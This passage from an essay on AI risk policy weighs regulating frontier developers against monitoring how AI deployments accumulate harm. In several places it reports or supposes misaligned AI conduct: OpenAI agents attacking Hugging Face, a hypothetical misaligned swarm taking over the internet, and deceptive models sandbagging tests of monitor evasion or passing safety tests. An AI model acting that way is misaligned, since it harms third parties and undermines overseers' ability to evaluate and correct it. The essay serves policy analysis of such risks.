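Several responses followed within months, and some were costly. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several state attorneys general opened inquiries into the Hugging Face incident, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported, the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety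 teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

| Response in 2026 | What it covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Its most capable models |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | Incidents, each reported separately |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One model |
| Anthropic's suspension of live internet access | All its internal evaluations |
| FTC subpoenas and demands for testimony | Incidents and safeguards at several companies |
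| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and auditors at six companies |

The companies mostly dealt with particular models and test arrangements. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public by shelving it, but released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The FTC's inquiry and the Accord are broader because they respond to the build-up of incidents, at least within each developer, and treat it as a sign of how the company is run.

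Every measure in the table concerns what a few developers' systems did or might do, which is mainly a decisive-route worry. None addresses the build-up of harm across society, such as falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI or the slow effects of chatbots on their users' judgment, though researchers published evidence of both in the same year. The break-ins were easier to act on than these gradual harms because they had a date, a victim and a company to subpoena. The auditors due by the end of December could approve all six companies without finding out how much hospitals and banks have come to depend on the companies' products.

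## What the decisive route implies: regulating frontier developers

If one AI system is enough to cause a catastrophe, a regulator could sensibly start with a list of six companies. Very few organizations can pay for the chips, electricity and staff needed to train the most capable models, so the regulator knows which ones to inspect. It also has to inspect them early, because a system with a decisive strategic advantage could stop people from correcting what went wrong.

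In most industries, the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to keep that threat for AI companies but doesn't think it is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. The threat of damages gives a company no reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

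The small number of developers makes regulation manageable, but the safety standard is demanding. Suppose five developers each finish four frontier models a year. A regulator would then have to judge 200 models in a decade. To keep the total chance of a catastrophe below 1%, the average risk per model would have to stay below about 1 in 20,000. No existing test can show that a model's risk is that low, especially if a deceptive AI would pass it. Many proposals would therefore also regulate what happens inside a company and how fast it develops AI.

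### From compute thresholds to embedded evaluators

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Regulators use it to pick out models that deserve attention before anyone knows what they can do, although it doesn't measure danger directly.

Pre-release tests examine the model itself, for example by checking whether it helps people build weapons. A licensing requirement goes further by making developers wait until they satisfy the regulator. But tests and licenses that apply only to public release don't cover internal deployment.

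Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could fill that gap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were an early trial of a similar arrangement, but Anthropic could redact the report. An inspector with legal powers could pass confidential evidence to a regulator without the company's permission.

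### What current rules require

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
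| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue line | A published safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The most capable models | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release |

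Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Act is less clear about internal deployment. Its preamble says that, under certain conditions, the obligations shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

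SB 53 covers internal use more directly. Large developers normally have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the state doesn't test the models, and developers don't need anyone's approval to release one. The Illinois audits will add an outside check. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

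The federal government has controlled frontier developers more tightly than its written policy suggests. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that kept two of Anthropic's models offline until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in *Lawfare* calls the result a licensing system in practice. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, not to judge whether a model is safe. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders couldn't tell what standard a model had to meet.

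### Three proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on the pace of progress |
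| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act fits the decisive route best, because its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

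A June draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The December proposals would all set a federal minimum and let states go further, an approach that Amodei and Mowshowitz both support.

Congress may still be too slow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress as nearly three years at the old rate.

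### How compute thresholds drift

A fixed threshold covers less danger every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C operations today, then t years from now it needs

C ÷ 6^t.

A capability that needed 10^26 operations therefore needs about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 3 × 10^24 after two. After two years, a developer could match the models that worried legislators with 3% of the compute in the legal definition. A compute threshold in a bill with an 18-month delay would be about 15 times too high by the time it took effect.

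This is already a practical problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest ones may have used more.

The details of SB 53 make the drift more serious. Its $500 million revenue test applies only to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that never crossed that threshold could earn billions from its models and have no obligations under the law. Even a company with one model above the threshold doesn't have to publish the law's transparency reports for its smaller models.

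Lowering the threshold helps for a while. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. If AI doubled the speed of this progress, so that efficiency improved 36-fold a year, the same reduction would offset less than eight months. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself as algorithms improve, but in California a state department can only recommend a change to the legislature each year.

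Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements that developers make afterwards. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures these by their compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improved model does as well on a benchmark as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute. With that gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. SB 53 does count the compute used for later fine-tuning, but an improvement that needs little compute adds almost nothing to the total. Such gains are often limited to one kind of task, so they don't always make the model more dangerous overall.

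Larger budgets and cheaper chips, by contrast, bring more developers over any fixed compute threshold each year, often with models well behind the best. The threshold should fall as efficiency improves if the danger is an absolute ability, such as designing a pathogen. If the danger is instead one developer's lead over everyone else, the threshold should move with the leading developers' compute, and many of the models above a fixed threshold hardly matter.

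### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another remedy is to regulate the company as a whole. An entity-based rule might apply to every developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. It would cover the company's small models, its internal agents and its security, regardless of how much compute any one training run used.

Regulating developers suits the decisive route well. A runaway lead would come from a whole research process in which many models write code, run experiments and train their successors, and no single model may look exceptional. Several proposals already tend toward this approach. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in July set requirements that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Amodei's framework covers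 only companies at or near the frontier.

A revenue test for deciding which developers to regulate would miss a well-funded start-up that had no customers because it kept its best model to itself, which is one of the more worrying cases on this route. A test based on research spending would catch it. Companies might also split themselves up to stay below the threshold, though SB 53 addresses this by counting the revenue of affiliates.

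Entity-based regulation slows the drift but doesn't end it. If the cost of a dangerous model keeps falling, a company below any spending threshold will eventually be able to afford one. By then the largest companies should be able to use the same methods with far more compute, so the small company would be unlikely to have a decisive lead. But its model could still do great harm if it were capable enough in absolute terms. A regulator could therefore also cover any model found in testing to have dangerous capabilities, whoever built it.

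### A waiting period for self-improvement

In September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up, mainly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because hundreds of OpenAI agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

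Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. But he rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

His November essay proposes legislation with five elements. As Parekh summarizes them, companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and the government or licensed testers could block its release or further training. The law would also require embedded evaluators and stop companies from advancing beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety. Finally, companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

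According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between a year and a year and a half, which is close to the extra time Amodei hopes for.

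A waiting period does more to slow progress as research gets faster. If a new generation takes 180 days to develop, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time. If automation cuts the development time to 14 days, the same wait doubles it. Even so, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow about four. Anthropic's version is therefore a safeguard against an extreme explosion and would hardly affect the present pace.

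The wait also depends on what counts as improving AI. Older models can continue the research in the meantime, and Anthropic may use the new one for safety and security work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same difficulty in limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but they prefer to exempt some safety work and products. They would still rather count harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel their research to avoid the limit.

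### What pretraining loss misses

Any limit on the pace of progress needs a measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

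Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures below, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this can matter. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

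| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that developers can change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or evaluate a model. A limit on loss might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

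Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this problem, but the companies would have to agree on the text.

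Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests, since Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan wants to add measures of overall capability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to what makes one system dangerous. But a deceptive model might deliberately do badly on a test of how well it evades monitoring. It would have much less chance to fake its pretraining loss, because pretraining constantly pushes that loss down.

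### Who would hold the power

Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that get a license. If the rules cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half. A limit on the speed of AI development can also protect the leader, because companies that must all develop at the same speed stay in the order they started.

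In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. That is a good reason for someone outside the industry to decide how fast companies may go, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

The concern is especially serious for the decisive route because, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn, a few people could seize power by keeping a superior AI for themselves. A regulator that blocked a model's release but let the developer keep using it would make that more likely. Westover and Sheffield exempt some products from their limit partly because outside access spreads power and lets the public see what models can do.

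A license also gives power to the government that grants it. A head of state who wanted an AI loyal to one person could threaten to withhold approval from any company that refused to build it. The danger would be greater if the standards were secret, because outsiders couldn't tell a safety decision from a political one.

Supporters of licensing can reply that training costs have already concentrated frontier AI in a few companies, and that placing evaluators inside those companies would make them easier to watch. The evaluators could look for secret loyalties as well as misaligned goals. This is a good answer to the worry about companies but a weaker one to the worry about governments, because the evaluators might report to the official who wants the loyal AI. Published standards, appeals to a court and evaluators from more than one organization would make abuse harder. Leaving states free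 to pass their own laws would also help, since a president doesn't control state governments.

### Models beyond the regulator's reach

Rules for American companies don't bind Chinese ones, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its files. According to Parekh, Amodei says the leading US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If they alone adopted Häggström's six waits at 14 days each, they would keep at least half of that lead. At 60 to 90 days each, they could lose all of it. Waits long enough to matter therefore probably require an agreement with China or some way to slow it down.

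Amodei wants both talks with China and strict export controls on chips. But the drift in compute thresholds also weakens these measures. backslashN notes that many plans for an international agreement rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which works less well if a dangerous model needs only a small one. A commenter adds that secret projects would then be easier to run, so a pause couldn't last as long.

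How much regulating frontier developers would help depends on what one system would need to cause a catastrophe. If it would need a lead over all other systems, regulating the leading developers would deal with most of the danger, because a copy that is months behind wouldn't have that lead. If a certain level of ability would be enough, regulation would only delay the danger until other developers reach that level. The delay would still be valuable if defenders used it to fix software vulnerabilities and prepare for pandemics.

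Frontier rules can also miss harm from models they do cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If 1,000 separate incidents each seriously injured ten people, 10,000 people would be hurt, and none of the incidents would meet the definition.

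## What the accumulative route implies: monitoring deployment

If harm builds up across many deployments, a regulator could inspect every AI product on the market, find nothing seriously wrong, and still miss the danger. Darius and colleagues point out that a system can produce bad results even when each part behaves well, so anyone assessing systemic effects has to look at the whole system. A government would need to know, for example, how many hospitals could keep working if their AI failed, or how many public decisions people still make.

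Making each product safer wouldn't solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could continue even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

### Incident reports

Lawmakers have developed incident reporting further than any other monitoring tool. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or policing, must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider must also investigate and correct the problem, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause. The authorities must notify the European Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days.

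The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reports of serious incidents as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. The Commission also wants its approach to fit the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework.

Other deadlines apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists them, along with a duty to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The American deadlines in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

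| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days |
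| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

California allows five times as long as New York. That difference could matter a great deal if an AI agent were breaking into other companies' computers, but it matters very little for damage that takes ten years to build up.

The trigger for a report limits Article 73 more than the deadline does. A provider has to report once it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of such a link. The Act includes incidents that a system causes indirectly. But nobody could establish such a link between one chatbot and a country's declining trust in its newspapers, and there may be no incident to report.

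Incident rates can also give the wrong impression of how much harm is building up. Suppose the use of an AI product triples in a year while reported incidents double. The provider can fairly say its product has become safer, because incidents per use have fallen by a third, but society still has twice as many incidents to deal with.

Even the count of safety incidents may be incomplete. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to an open letter that Uuk summarizes, the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them.

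### Monitoring products after sale

Post-market monitoring should find problems that don't cause a serious incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime to check whether each system still meets the Act's requirements.

The provision comes closest to addressing accumulation where it requires providers to analyze how their systems interact with others. But activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, a copy of the legal text, shows that this duty applies only "where relevant", and each provider examines only its own system's interactions. A company that sells hiring software could check that its product works properly with an employer's interview software, but it would have neither the data nor a clear duty to find out whether the applicants it rejects are also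 rejected everywhere else, as about a fifth of applicants were in the simulation by Kim and colleagues.

The EU has also postponed much of this system. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that most duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, not the monitoring and reporting duties. But providers monitor their systems to check compliance with Chapter III, so they will have little to check until it applies. The amended law, published on EUR-Lex, gives the Commission until September 2027 to provide a template for monitoring plans.

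### Supervisors who share data

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies, each watching a particular sector and sharing data about emerging risks with the others.

Sector supervisors are useful because the same failure has different consequences in different sectors. An hour-long AI outage might be a nuisance in a school but an emergency in a hospital. Darius and colleagues argue that systemic risks always depend on the field where they arise, so a single office of AI specialists would probably miss some of them.

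Without shared data, however, each supervisor may see too little to become concerned. Suppose the supervisors of banks, hospitals, airlines and power companies all use the same rule, which is to investigate a model after five reports of the same fault. If each receives two reports in a month about a model that all four sectors use, none of them investigates, even though they have eight reports between them.

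Kasirzadeh describes a similar division among people who study AI risks. Specialists in bias, catastrophic misuse and long-term effects use different categories and methods, which leaves gaps where risks can accumulate unnoticed.

The EU has moved some AI supervision to the Commission's AI Office. Under amendments published on EUR-Lex, the office alone supervises most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the office, so it could notice when one company's products cause similar problems in several countries.

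But exceptions cover critical infrastructure and some systems from banks and police forces, where a cascade could do some of the most damage. National authorities still have to tell the Commission about serious incidents in those sectors. If nothing has gone wrong, though, nobody has to tell it that every power company in a country depends on the same model.

### Stress tests and spare capacity

A stress test can reveal a weakness before anything fails. Vredenburgh notes that these tests became important for central banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The tester imagines a sudden shock, such as a fall in house prices, estimates how much a bank would lose, and checks whether it would still have the capital and ready cash that the rules require.

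A test for AI could start with the sudden loss of a widely used model for a week. Suppose ten hospitals use the model and all plan to switch to the same backup supplier, which can take on only three new customers at short notice. Each hospital would pass a test in which it alone lost the model, but seven would fail if the supervisor tested all ten together.

The comparison with banking has limits. The law sets a minimum for a bank's capital, but nobody has an equivalent measure of a society's ability to settle an election dispute after years of fake videos. Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

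Stress tests would also miss much of gradual disempowerment, because people could lose influence while every AI system worked reliably. Kulveit and colleagues call for research that estimates how far disempowerment has gone. As a partial check, a public agency could decide 100 cases a year without AI. If its staff could no longer do this, the agency would know it couldn't easily take the work back from AI.

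When a test finds a weakness, someone has to build resilience. Hospitals can practice working by hand, companies can keep a second supplier whose model fails on different problems, and exchanges can set up automatic trading pauses. These measures help whatever the cause of the failure, so a government doesn't have to predict which harm will come first.

Repairing damage faster can also do as much good as preventing it. In the earlier example, damage leveled off at 100 units because people repaired only a tenth of it each year. Repairing a fifth each year would bring the total down to 50, and so would halving the damage AI caused each year.

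Spare capacity costs money, though. A hospital that pays staff to practice a skill they rarely use will look less efficient than one that doesn't, until the software fails. Competition will therefore tend to reduce resilience unless regulators require it or somebody pays for it.

### Studies of long-term use

Harm to users' judgment or relationships may not appear in incident reports or stress tests. Li and colleagues want companies that sell AI for companionship or regular personal advice to provide evidence about sustained use. Testers could vary the order in which they tell a chatbot about their problems, the pauses between sessions and the chatbot's memory settings. They could then check whether the chatbot becomes more certain about an unresolved question, or exploits a weakness the user revealed in another context. Simulated users can help with these tests, but only studies of people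 can show that anyone has become dependent on a chatbot.

Such studies are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe a four-week experiment in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different types of chatbot interaction and conversation. The type made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so the experiment can't show that heavy use was the cause.

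Four weeks may also be too short. Suppose people who use an AI assistant check its answers 2% less often each month. A four-week study could easily miss a 2% change. After three years, they would be checking less than half as often as when they started.

Averages can also hide harm. Li and colleagues cite research on teenagers which found that social media use went with better moods for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. An AI companion could have no average effect on loneliness because it made half its users less lonely and the other half more lonely.

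A model studied for three years will probably be obsolete before the results come out. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that many models share. Li and colleagues suggest changing one feature, such as how a chatbot uses its memory, while keeping the others similar. A finding about memory or flattery could remain useful after companies replace the model.

### One deployment or all of them

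Regulators who wait for long studies may act too late. The precautionary principle is supposed to help prevent this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

But under the principle, each deployment can be acceptable on its own while all of them together warrant caution. Vredenburgh takes this problem from Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022). For instance, each additional hospital's scheduling tool adds almost no risk and brings real benefits.

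This problem is especially difficult on the accumulative route, because no single deployment could cause the catastrophe and a regulator who looks at one may find nothing to be cautious about. If each system might cause a catastrophe alone, a careful regulator could at least find a small chance of disaster in each one.

A regulator can't avoid the problem by choosing an option the principle recommends in both cases, because its recommendations conflict. Noticing that the danger is close may not help either, because the line between safe and unsafe is probably vague and no single additional deployment seems to cross it. Vredenburgh expects culture and other factors to determine how far ahead politicians look, and their record on climate change makes her pessimistic.

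An upcoming EU requirement shows how narrow the usual view is. Uuk reports that from December 2027, certain organizations must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it. A thousand public bodies could each truthfully report a small effect, and none would have to add up the results.

Under a rule for the whole set of deployments, a regulator would instead fix an overall limit and check whether each new deployment fits within it. Suppose a region has 20 hospitals and can cope if up to five lose their scheduling systems at once. If the regulator judged each hospital separately, all 20 could buy the same AI scheduler. Under the overall limit, only five could depend on it, and the other 15 would have to choose unrelated software or show in a drill that their staff could manage without it.

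The regulator would have to include hospitals approved in earlier years in its count. If it restarted the count every January and approved five a year, all 20 would depend on the same scheduler by the fourth year. A fixed limit also gives people a clear point at which to stop when there is no sharp line between safe and unsafe. Going from five hospitals to six makes no special difference, just as driving one mile an hour over the speed limit is little different from driving at it.

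The sixth hospital could reasonably complain that its software is no more dangerous than that of the first five. Fishery regulators face the same difficulty when they limit the total catch and then divide it among boats. The regulator could spread the burden by making all 20 hospitals hold drills, or by charging each one for depending on the common system.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises a deeper objection, that the principle is hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A very strict version might ban every hospital scheduler because each adds a tiny amount to some catastrophic risk. The limit of five avoids this by accepting a little risk in exchange for better scheduling. It works more like a budget than like strict precaution, but it is much easier to use.

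Such a rule would be harder to write for gradual disempowerment. A state could require that humans make a certain share of its court rulings and welfare decisions, but nobody knows what share would keep citizens influential.

### Unknown thresholds and unclear causes

Critics can object that monitoring is useless if nobody knows how much harm is too much. Kasirzadeh says setting thresholds would require risk assessments, historical evidence, expert opinion and regular updates, but doesn't propose any specific thresholds.

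Supervisors could still learn something about one kind of threshold. In the earlier model of cascades, the danger point comes when g, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, reaches 1. Supervisors could estimate g from

g = 1 − 1 ÷ (average number of failures per cascade).

If g kept rising, supervisors would know that the danger was increasing, even if their estimates of g were rough. To make those estimates, they would need incident reports that recorded which other failures each failure caused, including failures in other sectors. The reports would also have to cover minor failures, because a record of only the serious ones would make g look too high.

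It is often hard to show that AI caused a harm. This doesn't always matter. A central bank, for example, can require banks to hold larger reserves without knowing which one will get into trouble or why. But a government that wants to help young workers has to know whether AI or a weak economy is keeping them out of jobs.

Introducing AI gradually can provide better evidence. A tax agency could give AI to half its offices, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest a year later. This would work well for effects inside an office, such as lost skills, but badly for effects on a whole country, because people served by either group of offices would live with the same news and job market.

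### Monitoring without surveillance

Monitoring could add to the harm it is supposed to detect. Surveillance and lost trust are among the harms that bring about the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040. A government that read citizens' conversations with chatbots to protect their independence would give them good reason to censor themselves.

Li and colleagues reject unlimited surveillance. They want researchers to collect as little data as possible, get consent, keep it for a limited time and store it securely. Users should also be able to see and correct what a chatbot remembers about them, and to report a harmful pattern without having to identify one offending sentence.

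These safeguards are easier to apply to research volunteers than to a whole population. But supervisors can learn a great deal without personal data, such as which model a hospital uses, how long the hospital could work without it and when the hospital last held a drill. Monitoring conflicts much more with privacy when harms develop inside conversations, so voluntary studies are a better way to investigate those harms than government access to everyone's messages.

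Li and colleagues accept that long studies could delay useful products, and they would ask for less evidence about a tool that does one limited task than about a permanent personal adviser.

### If takeoff takes weeks

Deployment monitoring would be too slow for a very fast takeoff. If takeoff lasted six weeks, a supervisor who collected data every three months might miss the whole event. Even a 15-day reporting deadline would use up more than a third of the six weeks.

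This objection is correct, and faster paperwork wouldn't answer it. Governments would have to rely on controls inside the companies developing the most advanced systems. Monitoring could still help beforehand by showing which services would fail if AI were suddenly shut down. A government that had fixed those weaknesses could more easily switch off a dangerous system.

The objection also doesn't apply if AI takes years to spread through the economy. Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so the objection is a reason to supplement monitoring rather than abandon it.

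### Combining both kinds of oversight

Kasirzadeh's tiered framework would pair the network of sector bodies with a central authority that oversees advanced AI development. Both would build on existing institutions where possible.

The two parts could help each other. If evaluators inside a company found a serious flaw in a model, sector supervisors would know which hospitals and banks used it and which of them had a backup. If supervisors in several sectors noticed the same strange behavior, they could ask the central authority to examine the model. The EU's AI Office is well placed to connect the two because it supervises general-purpose models and receives some of the incident reports about products built on them.

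A combined system still has to divide its money and experts. Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to give equal attention to catastrophes caused by superintelligence and to how social harms compound. A simple model shows when an equal split would make sense.

Let w be the share of the total risk that would come from the decisive route if nobody did anything about either route. Let x be the share of effort that goes to that route, with the rest going to the accumulative route. Suppose each kind of risk falls as e^(−2 × its share of effort). The fraction of the total risk that remains is then

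w × e^(−2x) + (1 − w) × e^(−2(1 − x)).

This is smallest when

x = 1/2 + 1/4 × ln(w ÷ (1 − w)),

unless the formula gives a result above 1 or below 0, in which case one route gets everything.

| Weight on the decisive route (w) | Best share of effort for it (x) | Risk left with the best division | Risk left with an equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 37% | 37% |
| 70% | 71% | 34% | 37% |
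| 80% | 85% | 29% | 37% |
| 88% | About 100% | 24% | 37% |

If the weight on the decisive route is above about 88%, the best division puts all the effort into that route, even though some accumulative risk remains. At a weight of 70%, an equal division is only slightly worse than the best one. Putting all the effort into the decisive route would leave 39% of the risk, compared with 74% for the accumulative route. People who disagree moderately about the two routes could therefore agree on a roughly equal division without losing much. Someone who thinks weights of 50% and 90% are equally likely should use their average, 70%.

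These results depend heavily on the assumed value of 2 for how well effort works. If the value were 1, a 70% weight on the decisive route would give that route 92% of the effort, and any weight above 73% would give it everything. If the value were 4, the same 70% weight would give it only 61%. When effort is more effective, a more equal division is better because the first part of the effort on each route removes most of the risk that effort can remove there.

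The model also assumes that both kinds of work are equally effective. If monitoring's effectiveness were 0.5 instead of 2, the decisive route would get 75% of the effort even at equal weights. The model further assumes that the first bit of effort does the most good. But a network of supervisors might achieve little until most sectors had joined, and a government that paid for only a tenth of it could get almost nothing.

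Finally, the model treats every measure as helping with only one route. A hospital that can work without AI is better prepared both for a common software fault and for an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system. Measures that reduce both kinds of risk deserve more money than the formula suggests.
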